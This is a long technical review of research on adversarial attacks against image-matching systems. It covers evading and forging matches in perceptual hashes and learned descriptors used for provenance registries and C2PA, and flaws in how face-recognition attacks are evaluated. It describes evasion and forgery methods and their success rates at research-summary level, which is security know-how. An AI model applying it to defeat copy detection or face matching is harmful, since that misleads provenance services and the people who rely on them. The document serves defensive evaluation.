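In a 2023 study of perceptual similarity measures, Ghildyal and Liu also judged attacks by ranking. They counted an attack on any of their 12,227 sets of images as successful if it reversed a measure's ranking of two distorted versions of an image. Besides the gradient attacks described earlier, they tried changing a single pixel, which requires only the measure's output, and slightly warping the image. Images warped to mislead LPIPS also misled other measures. Both hand-designed and learned measures were vulnerable.

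But reversing the order in which a measure ranks two versions of an image can be much easier than moving a score across a threshold. If the measure rates the versions almost equally, a tiny change in score is enough to reverse them, even when every human judge prefers the same one. The study therefore showed that the scores have a weakness, but not how often a matcher built on them would fail.

*LipSim* (2023) introduced a similarity measure with proven robustness and tested it on retrieval from 500 photographs. Under attack, it sometimes returned a different nearest picture, though one with similar content. That may be tolerable in a search for similar scenes, but it counts as a miss in copy detection.

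### The design of the 2026 benchmark

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested attacks against fixed thresholds and, for forgery, against a full registry. In each setting they used 100 registered product photographs and limited changes to 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels. Each evasion attack started from the registered photograph itself. An edited copy would usually be easier to push below the threshold.

The threshold used in the attacks allowed one false match per million unrelated pairs. With 98,985 images in the registry, each unregistered query would produce about 0.1 false matches on average, which is high for a provenance service. A loose threshold makes evasion look harder, so the researchers re-scored the white-box evasions at one false match per 10 million pairs. Their transfer and forgery figures are for the looser threshold. At a stricter one, more transfer evasions and fewer forgeries would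 succeed.

The percentages are imprecise because they come from only 100 images. A measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 70%. The researchers also call their attacks simple, and a better attack might succeed more often, so a low success rate is weak evidence of security.

Their employer, Original Pictures Technologies, develops provenance software but made none of the methods they tested. They state that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the benchmark and analysis code and drafted the text, and that they reviewed the analysis code and edited the draft. Other researchers can check the figures using the public scripts and results for individual queries.

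### Evasion with full knowledge of the descriptor

At 2 grey levels, the white-box attack pushed all 100 photographs below the stricter threshold for each of five learned descriptors: the small DINOv2, SSCD, OpenCLIP, ISC21 and a 256-bit code derived from DINOv2. OpenCLIP is a general-purpose model trained to match pictures with captions, and ISC21 won the descriptor track of the 2021 challenge.

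SSCD lost less than 0.1 of its average precision in 2021 but lost every match in 2026, even though the 2026 perturbations were smaller, with a typical error of about 1.1 grey levels instead of 2.6. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the 2026 benchmark counts a match as lost whenever its score falls below the threshold, even if the right original still ranks first. The 2021 attack also penalised every pixel change and had to work through random edits, while the 2026 attack could use its whole perturbation budget to lower the score of one particular file. Still, SSCD's training doesn't protect it from an attacker who knows the model.

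The 256-bit code tests whether secrecy protects against attack. Its operator multiplies the DINOv2 descriptor by a secret table of random numbers and keeps only the sign of each result. Nobody can interpret the stored bits without the table, but an attacker who had it evaded the code for every image.

Hand-designed hashes were slightly harder to evade. At 2 grey levels, Kazempourradi and colleagues evaded the ISCC Image-Code for 81% of the photographs and pHash, another hash based on broad patterns of light and dark, for 74%. They evaded PDQ, a 256-bit hash from Meta used in programmes where companies share hashes of harmful images, for 22% of photographs at 2 grey levels, 56% at 4 and 97% at 8.

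The benchmark left out the better-known PhotoDNA and NeuralHash because Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA only for child-safety use, and Apple never released NeuralHash under a licence that would have allowed the test. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar outcomes. Imperceptible changes made NeuralHash miss images and produce false matches. Other researchers evaded PDQ and PhotoDNA without using the systems' internal details, and also forged matches to chosen targets.

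### Compression after the attack

The benchmark passed each attacked image to the descriptor software right after the attack had rounded it to 8 bits, with no platform resizing or compressing it in between. The 100% figure therefore applies only to the exact files that the attacker produced. Recompression might remove enough of a perturbation of 2 grey levels to restore the match, or it might leave the image unmatched.

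The random edits in the 2021 attack were meant to solve this problem, but they also made the attacker's task harder, because the attack could not rely on fine details that any one of the possible edits would destroy. Researchers could repeat the 2026 attacks, save each result through several common upload pipelines, and score the files again to see how much of the attacks' success in the benchmark depends on the attacker controlling the last version of the file.

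The evasion rates also don't measure how often people use such attacks. The researchers attacked every image in the sample, whereas a platform sees an unknown mixture of attacked images, ordinary copies and unrelated pictures. Someone who doesn't mind a visible change may have little reason to compute a perturbation. When Kazempourradi and colleagues placed registered photographs inside a screenshot template, even ISC21 ranked the right original first only 18% of the time. An imperceptible attack is more useful to someone who needs the picture to look untouched, such as a seller reusing a competitor's product photograph.

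### Transfer from public models

For their transfer attacks, Kazempourradi and colleagues computed the perturbations jointly on SSCD, OpenCLIP and the small version of DINOv2. At 8 grey levels, these perturbations defeated SSCD and every version of DINOv2.

Most of that is not transfer in the usual sense, because the attacker computed the perturbation with SSCD and the small DINOv2. The larger DINOv2 is a better test of transfer, and it failed too, so keeping the model size secret would not have helped. The code with the secret table is also based on DINOv2, and its failure suggests that the table protects the stored bits but not the match. If an attacker moves the public DINOv2 descriptor far enough, the bits computed from it will change whatever the table contains.

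The attack was much less effective against models outside the group. It evaded ISC21 for 10% of the photographs, although ISC21 and SSCD learned the same task from the same image collection. It never evaded PDQ or 256-bit pHash, but with only 100 images the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. Attacks on video gave a similar result. Perturbations that defeated DINOv2 and SSCD on all 30 clips at 4 grey levels did not transfer to any of the hand-designed video hashes.

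This agrees with the 2021 finding that perturbations work mainly on the model used to compute them. A private model can therefore be an obstacle to an attacker who cannot query it, but less so if the operator started from a popular public network, because the attacker can guess the likely candidates and compute the perturbation against all of them. The benchmark tried only one group of three models, and a group with a model closer to ISC21 might have done better.

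The perturbations transferred poorly to hashes, except for the ISCC code, which they evaded for about half of the photographs at every budget, including 54% at 2 grey levels. A larger budget should make a gradient attack more successful, so an evasion rate that hardly changes with the budget suggests an abrupt step in the calculation. Kazempourradi and colleagues identify one in the trimming of uniform borders. On a product photograph with a white background, a faint change to the white area can switch the trimming off. The product then fills less of the 32 by 32 grid, which changes the code.

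Border trimming may also explain much of the 81% evasion rate in the white-box test. A photograph whose subject fills the frame has no uniform border to trim, so the ISCC code may resist small perturbations better on news or holiday pictures. The attack experiments did not test this, because they used only product photographs.

### Forgery and why copy detectors were easiest to steer

To test forgery, Kazempourradi and colleagues started with a photograph of an unregistered product and tried to make it match a chosen registered one. The table compares the results with how well each descriptor finds ordinary edited copies at the stricter threshold.

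| Descriptor | Edited copies found | White-box evasion at 2 grey levels | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 | 75.5% | 100% | 87% at 4 grey levels, 100% at 8 |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 100% | 60% at 4 grey levels, 97% at 8 |
| DINOv2, small | 61.2% | 100% | 36% at 8 grey levels |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 22% | 6% at 16 grey levels |
| ISCC Image-Code | 42.7% | 81% | 4% at 16 grey levels |
| OpenCLIP | 35.6% | 100% | 5% at 8 grey levels |

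The four learned descriptors were easier to forge the better they were at finding edited copies. Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute this to smoothness. Training makes a copy detector's descriptor change gradually as a picture is edited, and a forger can follow those changes towards the target.

Smoothness close to the starting image cannot be the whole explanation. The attack evaded all four learned descriptors for every photograph at 2 grey levels, so each had a gradient that an attacker could use. But a forger must move further from the starting image than an evader, so the gradient must stay useful over a longer distance. Copy detectors may be unusually smooth over that distance.

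The level of the threshold probably matters too. Training for copy detection gives edited versions of one picture similar descriptors and gives other pictures different ones, even when they show similar objects. Unrelated pairs therefore get low scores, and an operator can use a fairly low threshold without accepting many of them. A low threshold catches heavily edited copies, but it also lets a forger succeed with a descriptor that is only roughly like the target's. OpenCLIP's descriptors depend more on what a picture shows. Two different white mugs may score so highly that the threshold has to be close to the maximum to exclude them, and a forger must then reproduce the target's descriptor almost exactly. OpenCLIP's poor results at finding edited copies under the strict threshold fit this explanation.

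The benchmark doesn't separate the two explanations. To do that, researchers would have to report how far each unrelated image starts from the threshold and how steeply its score rises during the attack. If the difference is mainly that unrelated images start closer to the copy detectors' thresholds, raising those thresholds would help against forgery, but the detectors would miss more copies. If the scores also rise more steeply under attack, raising the thresholds would help less.

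Neither explanation applies to the hashes. PDQ found more edited copies than OpenCLIP but resisted forgery at twice the budget. As with the toy hash in the theory section, a forger must set particular bits, while an evader can change whichever bits are easiest. With 100 images, the 4% and 6% rates are too close to rank ISCC and PDQ. The earlier forgeries against PDQ show that its low rate here is not a general limit.

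In these results, the descriptor that recovers the most records from cropped and captioned copies also makes it easiest for an attacker to attach somebody else's record to a new picture, which complicates the choice of descriptor for a provenance service. A second check might catch the forgery, because the forged image still shows a different product from the one in the registry. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a check that looks for matching local details in the query and the stored original, but only on ordinary edited and unregistered images. It found 60.9% of edited copies, against 61.2% for DINOv2 alone at a comparable rate of false matches. Many of the false matches were near-copies of registered designs, whose local details did match. The check still needs to be tested on forged pictures of unrelated products, which are a different case.

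A forger can also work from the target's descriptor alone, since the matcher uses nothing else about the reference. Under C2PA, the manifest includes the soft-binding value, so anyone who has the manifest can read it. Publishing the raw descriptor is also a privacy risk. The researchers trained a network to rebuild small pictures from descriptors, and the results were recognisable in colour, layout and type of object. When they used the pictures rebuilt from DINOv2 descriptors as queries, 1.7% retrieved the right original from 5,000 images, about 85 times the rate expected by chance. They recommend that services keep raw descriptors on their own servers.

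### When a watermark breaks the match

A provenance service may cause an evasion by accident, because many services both register an image's descriptor and add an invisible watermark, which changes the pixels. Kazempourradi and colleagues marked their registered photographs with TrustMark, an openly licensed watermarking model, and compared each marked image with its unmarked original at the stricter threshold. The two no longer matched for 62.0% of the images with ISCC, 17.7% with SSCD, 5.7% with DINOv2's small version and 0.3% with PDQ.

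The researchers think the ISCC code fails for the same reason as in the transfer attack. The watermark leaves a faint pattern in the white background, which changes how the software trims the border. Trimming does have a benefit, since the ISCC code was the only hash in the benchmark to survive padding added around the picture.

The watermark results show how much the direction of a change matters for DINOv2. On a separate set of 85 images, TrustMark at the same setting produced a typical error of about 2 grey levels, nearly twice that of the smallest evasion attack. Yet the attack broke the DINOv2 match for every photograph, while the watermark broke it for about one in 18. TrustMark's pattern is designed to carry a message, not to lower a DINOv2 score. The watermark broke SSCD matches more often, which suggests that such patterns are not random noise either and can happen to change an image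 in a direction that harms one descriptor but not another.

Ordinary lookups find fewer edited copies if the operator computes the descriptor before adding the watermark. The service found 19% of edited copies of the marked images when the registry held ISCC codes of the unmarked originals, and 47% when it held codes of the marked images. An operator can avoid this loss by adding the watermark first and computing the descriptor from the file it publishes. That doesn't help if somebody else adds a watermark later, such as a platform that marks pictures on upload.

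## Edited images that still match the original

Doctoring the registered photograph is easier than raising an unrelated picture's score until it matches, because the copy already matches and only has to keep matching. Changing the number on a sign, or one face in a crowd, leaves nearly all of the picture as it was, so the descriptor barely changes and the forger often doesn't need to compute a perturbation.

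Such images also occur without an attack. In their product catalogue, Kazempourradi and colleagues found 54 photographs that were recoloured or re-mounted versions of registered ones. With the threshold set so that 1% of unregistered queries produced a match, SSCD matched these variants to the registered photograph in 139 of 216 tests, the small DINOv2 in 96, PDQ in 31 and pHash in 3. The researchers had identified the variants partly by their similarity under SSCD, PDQ and the larger DINOv2, so these descriptor families would probably match a smaller share of variants in general.

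### An average hash with one cell changed

The average hash is one of the simplest perceptual hashes. It shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey cells, takes the mean of the 64 values, and writes 1 for every cell brighter than the mean and 0 for the rest. Suppose the matcher treats two images as a match when their hashes differ by up to 10 bits.

One cell covers about 1.6% of the picture. In a photograph 1,024 pixels square, that is a block of 128 by 128 pixels, enough for a face or a number plate. Editing the cell can change its value by at most 255 grey levels, so the mean can move by at most 255/64, or just under 4. The edited cell's bit may flip, but any other bit flips only if its cell's value lies between the old mean and the new one. If the other 63 values are spread evenly from 0 to 255, about one of them falls in that band, so even the most extreme edit gives a distance of about 2. A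 change of 60 levels moves the mean by less than one level, so usually only the edited cell's bit can flip.

Very low-contrast pictures are an exception. In a night scene whose cells all lie between 0 and 20, painting one cell white raises the mean by nearly 4 levels. About a dozen other cells may lie between the old and new means, in which case the edit could break the match.

Some edits flip no bits. Turning a 3 into an 8 hardly changes the average brightness of its cell, and recolouring a coat at the same brightness leaves the average of every cell unchanged. A tolerance of 10 also allows very large edits. A repainted cell has perhaps an even chance of staying on the same side of the mean, so if the mean doesn't change, somebody could repaint about 20 cells, nearly a third of the picture, and still have a fair chance of a match.

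A tolerance of 10 would be much too loose for a large registry. Among the benchmark's 98,985 product photographs, the average hash found no edited copies at the 1% setting, presumably because too many different products on white backgrounds have the same 64-bit hash. But lowering the tolerance doesn't make the hash a test for tampering, because a tolerance of 2 still accepts most one-cell edits and even a tolerance of zero accepts the altered digit.

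### Small edits and ordinary recompression

Better descriptors have the same difficulty, because a meaningful edit can be a smaller change than a harmless one. If saving a grey photograph of a million pixels again changes each pixel by about 4 grey levels, the L2 length of the change is 4 × √1,000,000 = 4,000. If someone repaints a digit in the photograph, changing 600 pixels by 150 levels each, the length is 150 × √600, or about 3,700. A matcher has to accept the first change, so it can't reject the second on size alone.

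Developers have tried to train descriptors that respond to the content of the edit instead. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) describes a fingerprint trained to ignore recompression, minor crops and brightness changes but respond to changes in what the picture shows. This is hard to do with a few hundred numbers, which would have to register every detail that somebody might want to alter.

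Kazempourradi and colleagues tested existing descriptors on 6,000 edited images made from 500 registered product photographs. They altered a smooth patch covering 1, 3, 10 or 25% of each image, always in a place with some texture. They pasted in part of another photograph, copied one part of the image over another, filled the patch in with a conventional or a learned inpainting method, changed its colours, or covered it with a flat label carrying new text. They then compressed, shrank or slightly cropped some of the results and left the others as they were.

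SSCD still ranked the right original first for 97.9% of the edited images, the small DINOv2 for 93.4%, PDQ for 74.6% and the ISCC code for 50.2%. Cropping probably explains much of the gap, since the hashes performed poorly on crops elsewhere in the benchmark.

The size of the edit mattered much more when the score also had to pass a threshold. At the 1% setting, SSCD matched only 33% of the images in which a quarter of the area had changed, but 99% of those in which 1% had changed, so nearly every image with an edit that small would pass as the unaltered original.

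The larger edits are less of a success for tamper detection than they seem, because when the score falls below the threshold, the system reports no match, as it would for an unregistered picture, and the user doesn't learn that an altered original exists. The 33% may also be lower than it would be for other kinds of picture. Most of a product photograph can be plain background, so an edit that covers a quarter of the image and avoids plain areas may replace most of the product. In a street scene that fills the frame, an edit of the same size would leave more of the original detail.

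### Restoring the score after a large edit

If an edit does push the score below the threshold, an attacker can add a faint perturbation to raise it again. This takes a smaller change than matching an unrelated image, because the edited copy starts closer to the threshold. In the theory section's worked example, an unrelated image needed an L2 change of about 1.3 to reach the threshold of 0.75. With the same gradient length of 0.5, a doctored copy that has dropped to 0.70 needs a change of only 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. The attacker can spread the perturbation over the whole picture, so the edited face or number doesn't have to change much.

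With the average hash, if an edit flips 12 bits and the matcher allows up to 10, the attacker has to restore only two of the flipped bits, and can choose the two whose cells are closest to the mean.

The benchmark tested edits and perturbations separately, so it gives no success rate for the combination. Its forgeries often succeeded against SSCD even from unrelated photographs, which suggests that a doctored copy should be easier to match, since it starts much closer to the original. The forgeries failed against the hashes, but that is weak evidence that a doctored copy would fail too, because it may be only a few bits short of a match.

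### Comparing the picture region by region

In the example of the repainted digit, recompression and the edit produce changes of similar length over the whole picture. But within the digit's 600 pixels, the edit changes each pixel by 150 levels and recompression by about 4. A comparison of that region alone would easily tell them apart.

To compare regions, the service must have the registered original and align the query with it. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried two alignment methods. SIFT with RANSAC, a long-established method, finds distinctive points in both pictures and calculates the shift, scaling and rotation that align most of them. DISK with LightGlue does something similar using neural networks. SIFT aligned 95.6% of the edited images and DISK aligned 99.0%.

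The researchers then mapped the differences between the aligned pictures. They set each map's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the pixels in unedited originals after the same compression, shrinking or cropping. They scored the maps with F1, which combines the share of flagged pixels that had been edited with the share of edited pixels that were flagged. A perfect map scores 1. The last column uses whichever threshold turned out best, which a real service could not know in advance.

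| Difference map, after SIFT alignment | F1 at the preset threshold | F1 at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred difference between pixels | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| All five maps combined | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| LPIPS | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| SSIM, a measure of structural similarity | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| DINOv2 descriptors of small patches | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| PDQ hashes of 64 tiles | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The simplest map did best. Cutting the picture into tiles and hashing each one, the obvious repair for a perceptual hash, failed almost completely because JPEG compression alone flipped bits in the tile hashes. Many tiles probably contain little but plain background, so the numbers behind their bits would lie close to the cut-offs, as they did for the easiest bits to flip in the toy hash.

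Replaced text was the easiest edit to locate with the pixel map (F1 of 0.93), followed by recolouring (0.84). Learned inpainting was the hardest (0.56), since filling in a smooth background may change few pixels. Most of these figures apply only when the service has already found the right original. When the researchers counted a wrong first result as a failure, the pixel map's overall F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.73 with SSCD as the search method, 0.69 with the small DINOv2, 0.53 with PDQ and 0.35 with the ISCC code. Also requiring the search score to pass its threshold would lower these F1 scores further.

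This kind of map is more useful for locating a possible edit than for determining whether an image was edited. At the preset threshold, it flags an average of about 1% of the pixels in an unedited image, which is as much of the image as the smallest edits covered. The number of flagged pixels therefore can't distinguish an unedited image from one with such a small edit, although a compact cluster is more suspicious than scattered specks.

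The localisation test also had no attacker who tried to hide the edit from the map. The LPIPS and DINOv2 maps rely on neural networks, so an attacker might lower their readings with a perturbation as easily as in the attacks on whole-image scores. The pixel map should be harder to fool, because reducing a pixel difference requires making the region look more like the original, which gradually undoes the edit. However, blurring leaves some room for fine changes that cancel out, so this still needs testing.

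### A fingerprint as a guard against copied watermarks

Some provenance systems use a similarity check to catch watermarks copied from another picture. An invisible watermark in the picture carries an identifier, which is used to look up the signed manifest. Since an attacker can copy the watermark onto another picture, the manifest also holds a fingerprint of the original. The service accepts the manifest only if the fingerprint of the submitted picture is close enough to the stored one.

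Awan and Collomosse evaluated this check on 1,000 photographs from a public collection, each with a TrustMark watermark. They made 5,000 harmless pairs by compressing each photograph at two quality levels, cropping it by 5%, and raising its brightness or contrast by 10%. They made 2,000 attack pairs by re-watermarking the photographs with the identifiers of other photographs chosen at random.

| Fingerprint | Attacks rejected, out of 2,000 |
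|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained to name objects | 418 (20.9%) |
| SimProv, trained to verify photographic identity | 1,471 (73.6%) |
| DINO, a general-purpose image model | 1,994 (99.7%) |
| SSCD, trained for copy detection | 2,000 (100%) |

In every attack, the picture under inspection was a different photograph from the registered one. Awan and Collomosse did not test edited copies of the registered photograph, and they describe no attacker who altered pixels to pass the fingerprint check. The 99.7% is the rate at which DINO told unrelated photographs apart, so it isn't evidence that the check would catch a changed face. The partial-edit results suggest that it usually wouldn't. Someone who edits a watermarked photograph may not even have to copy the watermark, because it can survive in the rest of the picture.

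The way they set the distance limit also favours the check. For each fingerprint, they set it at 1.2 times the largest distance among the harmless pairs, so every harmless pair was certain to pass. The harmless edits were mild. If the system also had to accept pictures that were cropped by half or captioned, the limit would have to be looser, and more attacks would pass.

Six of the 2,000 unrelated photographs passed under DINO, or about one in 333. A fraudster who would accept any respectable manifest for a fabricated picture could therefore search a few hundred registered photographs for one that is close enough, without changing a pixel. No photograph passed under SSCD, but with 2,000 trials its true failure rate could still be about 0.15%, even if the trials were independent. A descriptor that rejects every random photograph may also still accept one that an attacker has prepared, and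 SSCD was among the easiest descriptors to forge in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues.

Awan and Collomosse warn that such an attacker could use a fingerprint stored openly in the manifest to craft an image that passes. Their system therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the service show that the two fingerprints are close enough without revealing the stored one. Producing the proof took about 2.9 seconds for DINO, and checking it took about a third of a second.

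The proof hides the stored numbers, but an attacker may not need them if the photograph is published. Anyone who has the photograph and the fingerprinting model can compute the fingerprint, and DINO and SSCD are both public. A private model would make this harder, but the design has the verifier compute the query's fingerprint, possibly in a browser extension, which would put a copy of the model on users' computers.

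### Why a soft binding cannot serve as a hard one

In C2PA, a hard binding is a cryptographic hash that ties a manifest to its file. The software that creates the manifest hashes the file's contents and puts the result in the signed record. A validator later hashes the file again and compares the two hashes. In its implementation guidance, C2PA requires every manifest to have a hard binding and recommends SHA-256 for the hash.

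Earlier designs hashed only listed byte ranges of the file, and C2PA found that an attacker could have added content outside those ranges that changed the picture without changing the hash. The guidance therefore has the software hash everything in the file except a short list of exclusions.

Kazempourradi and colleagues report that version 2.4 of the C2PA specification states that a soft binding shall not be used as a hard binding. A signature over a cryptographic hash authenticates one exact sequence of data. A fingerprint with a tolerance matches a range of pictures, including recompressed copies, copies with a new number on the sign, and unrelated pictures that an attacker has altered to match. If a fingerprint were the only link between the manifest and the picture, the signature would appear to authenticate all of them. A watermark has a similar weakness, since it can survive an edit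 or be copied to another image.

According to C2PA's guidance on copied watermarks, if the fingerprints don't match, somebody has modified the asset or it isn't the original. But matching fingerprints do not show that the asset is unmodified.

Young and colleagues similarly concluded that fingerprinting is not a viable route to high-confidence validation. They went through 60 possible combinations of results from the manifest, the watermark and the fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of them required a matching cryptographic hash. In those cases, either the file still carried a valid manifest, or its watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file.

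Harmless changes also break a hard binding, but C2PA can account for those made with compatible software. If a newspaper crops a photograph, its editing program writes a new manifest with a new hash, records the crop, and links to the original. Platforms that remove manifests break this chain, and the service then has only a similarity match and a mismatched hash.

A valid hard binding also doesn't show whether the signed picture was genuine. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a screenshot of an AI-generated image and uses a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera photograph, and the hash still matches. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a white paper based on a longer technical study, argues that people should not yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

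### Showing the registered original to a person

When the hash test fails and only a similarity match is left, a service can show the user the registered picture beside the submitted one. C2PA recommends manual review of any manifest found by fingerprint. In its guidance's example, Mallory replaces the manifest on an old video of civil unrest with his own and presents the video as recent. A news producer looks up the fingerprint, which only has to find a candidate, in this case a video with an earlier manifest. The producer then checks by eye that the two videos are the same and sees that the candidate is years older.

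Comparing the pictures by eye is less reliable when the edit is small. A reviewer may miss one changed digit in a busy street scene, and a thumbnail may be too small to show it. Young and colleagues suggest displaying where edits occurred alongside thumbnails of the source images. The edited region can come from the manifest if the editing software recorded it. Locating an undeclared edit would require a difference map like those in the benchmark.

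The same display also helps when an attacker tries to make a genuine photograph look fake. In another scenario from Young and colleagues, the attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to the photograph, and the tool correctly records that AI modified it. A validator that shows only that label makes the photograph look fake, but a user who can see the original and the small edited area can judge how much the change matters.

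Young and colleagues note that storing pictures for review costs much more than storing hashes. Some owners also may not want a registry to keep or display their originals. A registry that holds only descriptors can still find a likely source, but it has no original to compare region by region or show to a reviewer.

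## Face verification: what re-scoring published results shows

A face matcher must accept two different photographs of the same person, perhaps taken years apart, whereas a provenance registry looks for copies of one picture. The matcher therefore standardises each photograph before computing a descriptor, and an attacker's pixel changes go through that process too. Many published tests of attacks on face recognition left out some or all of this step and used thresholds from earlier papers. Their success rates may therefore be a poor guide to how the attacks would perform against a matcher in real use.

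### From a photograph to a score

Before computing a descriptor, a face matcher detects the face, aligns its landmarks with a standard template and crops the photograph. Alignment improves accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites an experiment in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a face recognition network, from 98.87% to 99.63%.

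The crop is a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels, with the eyes in nearly the same place no matter how the photographer framed the picture.

Skipping alignment changes the scale of the face. If the software shrinks a whole photograph from 256 to 112 pixels across, each output pixel covers about 2.3 original pixels. In the photographs that Parlayıcı and colleagues used, the aligned crop was about 199 pixels across, so each output pixel covered about 1.8. An aligned face therefore reached the network about 1.28 times as large as an unaligned one.

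### What thirteen evaluations gave the network

Parlayıcı and colleagues examined how thirteen methods for altering face photographs had been tested. They read the evaluation code for ten, but had only the attack code for two and only the paper for one.

TIP-IM, from 2021, was the only method whose evaluation detected and aligned the face. Four others cropped the image to a face detector's box, without alignment. Seven resized the whole image, although one of these used photographs that were already aligned. The paper on the remaining method didn't document this step.

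Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Two papers reported results for the same earlier method, AMT-GAN, on the same collection of photographs and at the same nominal thresholds. Against one recognition network, one paper reported a success rate of 77.0% and the other 53.3%. In another project, the impersonation test cropped the face while the dodging test resized the whole photograph, so even these two results came from different matchers.

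### The same files in a realistic pipeline

The researchers took photographs that attacks had already perturbed and scored each file with two pipelines. One resized the whole photograph, and the other detected, aligned and cropped the face. Each pipeline had its own threshold, set for a false-match rate of 1%. The researchers didn't recompute any perturbations, so the attack was identical in both tests.

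The researchers counted a dodge as successful if the perturbed photograph no longer matched the original. They generated each perturbation using three recognition networks and tested it on a fourth. The results below are averages over the four possible choices of target network.

| Attack | Success, whole image | Success, aligned crop | Loss in percentage points | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
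| Standard transfer attack | 54.8% | 24.4% | 30.5 | 56% |
| Uniform-budget attack | 89.7% | 72.5% | 17.2 | 19% |
| Budget-allocating attack | 92.9% | 86.0% | 6.9 | 7% |

The standard attack is MI-FGSM, a many-step gradient method from 2018 that carries some of each step's direction into the next. It could change any pixel value by up to 16 grey levels. The budget-allocating attack uses a neural network to set how much each pixel may change, up to about 26 grey levels, and puts most of the change on the face.

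The budget-allocating attack, which lost the least, is the researchers' own, from a paper under review elsewhere. They disclose this and base their argument mainly on the standard attack. The 7% also overstates how well their method held up against newer recognition networks. On three that were not used to compute the perturbations, it lost between 20% and 69% of its success. The standard attack lost 90% to 98%, and its average success fell from 40.9% to 1.9%. Results from two commercial services were in the same direction.

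The 56% loss depends on how the researchers generated the perturbations. They computed them partly with FaceNet, but gave it images with the wrong brightness scaling. When they regenerated the attack with each network's own preprocessing, the loss fell to 36%. On the newer networks, the regenerated attack still lost 71% to 93% of its success.

Comparing a photograph with its own original is another simplification, since a real system usually holds other pictures of the person. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 142 people who each had one to nine other photographs, and counted a dodge only if none of those matched. The standard attack lost 27.5 points in this test, compared with 37.5 against the original photograph.

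A mistake in the researchers' alignment code could also have produced the drop. They checked this by using the detector, alignment and networks from an existing recognition library, and a whole-image attack still lost 38 to 55 points.

### Why the perturbation stopped working

The researchers introduced the parts of the realistic pipeline one at a time to measure the effect of each. The change in resampling weakened the standard attack by 26.6 points. Cropping weakened it by only 4.7 points, even though the aligned crop discards 39% of the photograph and any perturbation there, and rotation weakened it by 1.5. The perturbation also made the detector misplace the landmarks slightly, which helped the attacker by 1.8 points. These figures depend on the order of the steps, and each step had a new threshold, but resampling clearly had the largest effect.

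Resampling computes the pixels of the smaller image from selected positions in the larger one. Suppose an attack brightens every odd column by 16 grey levels and darkens every even column by 16. A crude resizer that keeps only the odd columns produces a small image that is 16 levels brighter everywhere, while one that keeps only the even columns produces an image 16 levels darker. Real resizers blend neighbouring pixels, which weakens the effect, but the effect of a finely detailed perturbation still depends on exactly where the samples fall.

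The researchers tested this by moving the sampling positions by half an output pixel, or slightly more than one pixel of the original photograph. The standard attack's success rate against one network, IR152, fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. The budget-allocating attack lost at most 3.5 percentage points against any network, but it was sensitive to the size of the face. Its success rate against IR152 fell from 95.3% when the face had the same scale as in the whole-image test to 71.0% when the face was 1.28 times as large.

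Another experiment kept the attack method and average budget fixed to separate the effect of where the attacker used that budget from the effect of fine detail.

| Where the attack spent its budget | Detail in the perturbation | Loss in the aligned pipeline, points | Loss from a half-pixel shift, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the image | Fine | 21.7 | 31.2 |
| Mostly on the face | Fine | 6.9 | 16.6 |
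| Evenly over the image | Coarse | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| Mostly on the face | Coarse | 4.2 | 0.2 |

Coarse perturbations almost eliminated the sensitivity to the half-pixel shift. Concentrating on the face reduced the loss in the aligned pipeline, but that comparison is harder to interpret because the face-weighted attacks could change some pixels by 32 grey levels instead of 16. They also succeeded more than 90% of the time on whole images, and with so many scores far below the threshold, a moderate rise in similarity would bring few back above it.

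Sampling positions also affect how well attacks transfer between networks. FaceNet takes images of 160 by 160 pixels, while the other three networks take 112 by 112. When the researchers made FaceNet sample whole images at the same positions as the others, the loss the standard attack caused on FaceNet rose from 9.5 to 28.5 points. Some of the apparent transfer between different network designs therefore came from identical resizing.

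### Optimising through the alignment

An attacker who knows that the matcher aligns faces can include alignment in the attack calculation. The transformation from photograph to crop is smooth, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the score with respect to the original pixels. Parlayıcı and colleagues did this for about half of the optimisation steps and used the whole image for the rest. They also moved the landmarks slightly at random, since detectors differ in where they place them.

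With this change, the standard attack's success rate in the aligned pipeline rose from 24.4% to 74.6%, and the budget-allocating attack's rose from 86.0% to 98.2%. The standard attack also improved on whole images, from 54.8% to 68.2%. For the budget-allocating attack, about half of the improvement came from randomly rescaling the image during optimisation, which uses no landmarks, and the rest came from knowledge of the alignment.

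On the three newer networks, the standard attack's success rate rose from 1.9% to 47.3%, and the budget-allocating attack's from 35.1% to 83.9%. Both still did about 9 points worse than on whole images, so the change didn't fully solve the problem on these networks. LowKey, an early privacy tool, had already optimised through alignment in 2021, but later work dropped the practice.

An attack designed only for aligned crops can fail on whole images. Before testing TIP-IM, the researchers predicted that it would do better in the realistic, aligned pipeline because it computes its perturbation on an aligned crop. It succeeded 42.9% of the time in that pipeline and 17.8% on whole images. Among the four attacks compared, TIP-IM came last by 42.4 points on whole images, but its result in the aligned pipeline was within the range of the other three. The researchers' settings for TIP-IM differed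 from the original ones, so these rates may not match its published performance, but it did better in the aligned pipeline on all four networks.

On one newer network, an attack succeeded 74.7% of the time on whole images, 20.0% on aligned crops and only 10.0% on a detector's boxes. This contradicted another of their predictions, that the box would give results between the other two because it removes the background but doesn't standardise the face. A plain box is therefore not a safe substitute for alignment in an evaluation, although four of the thirteen methods used one.

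### Four copied thresholds

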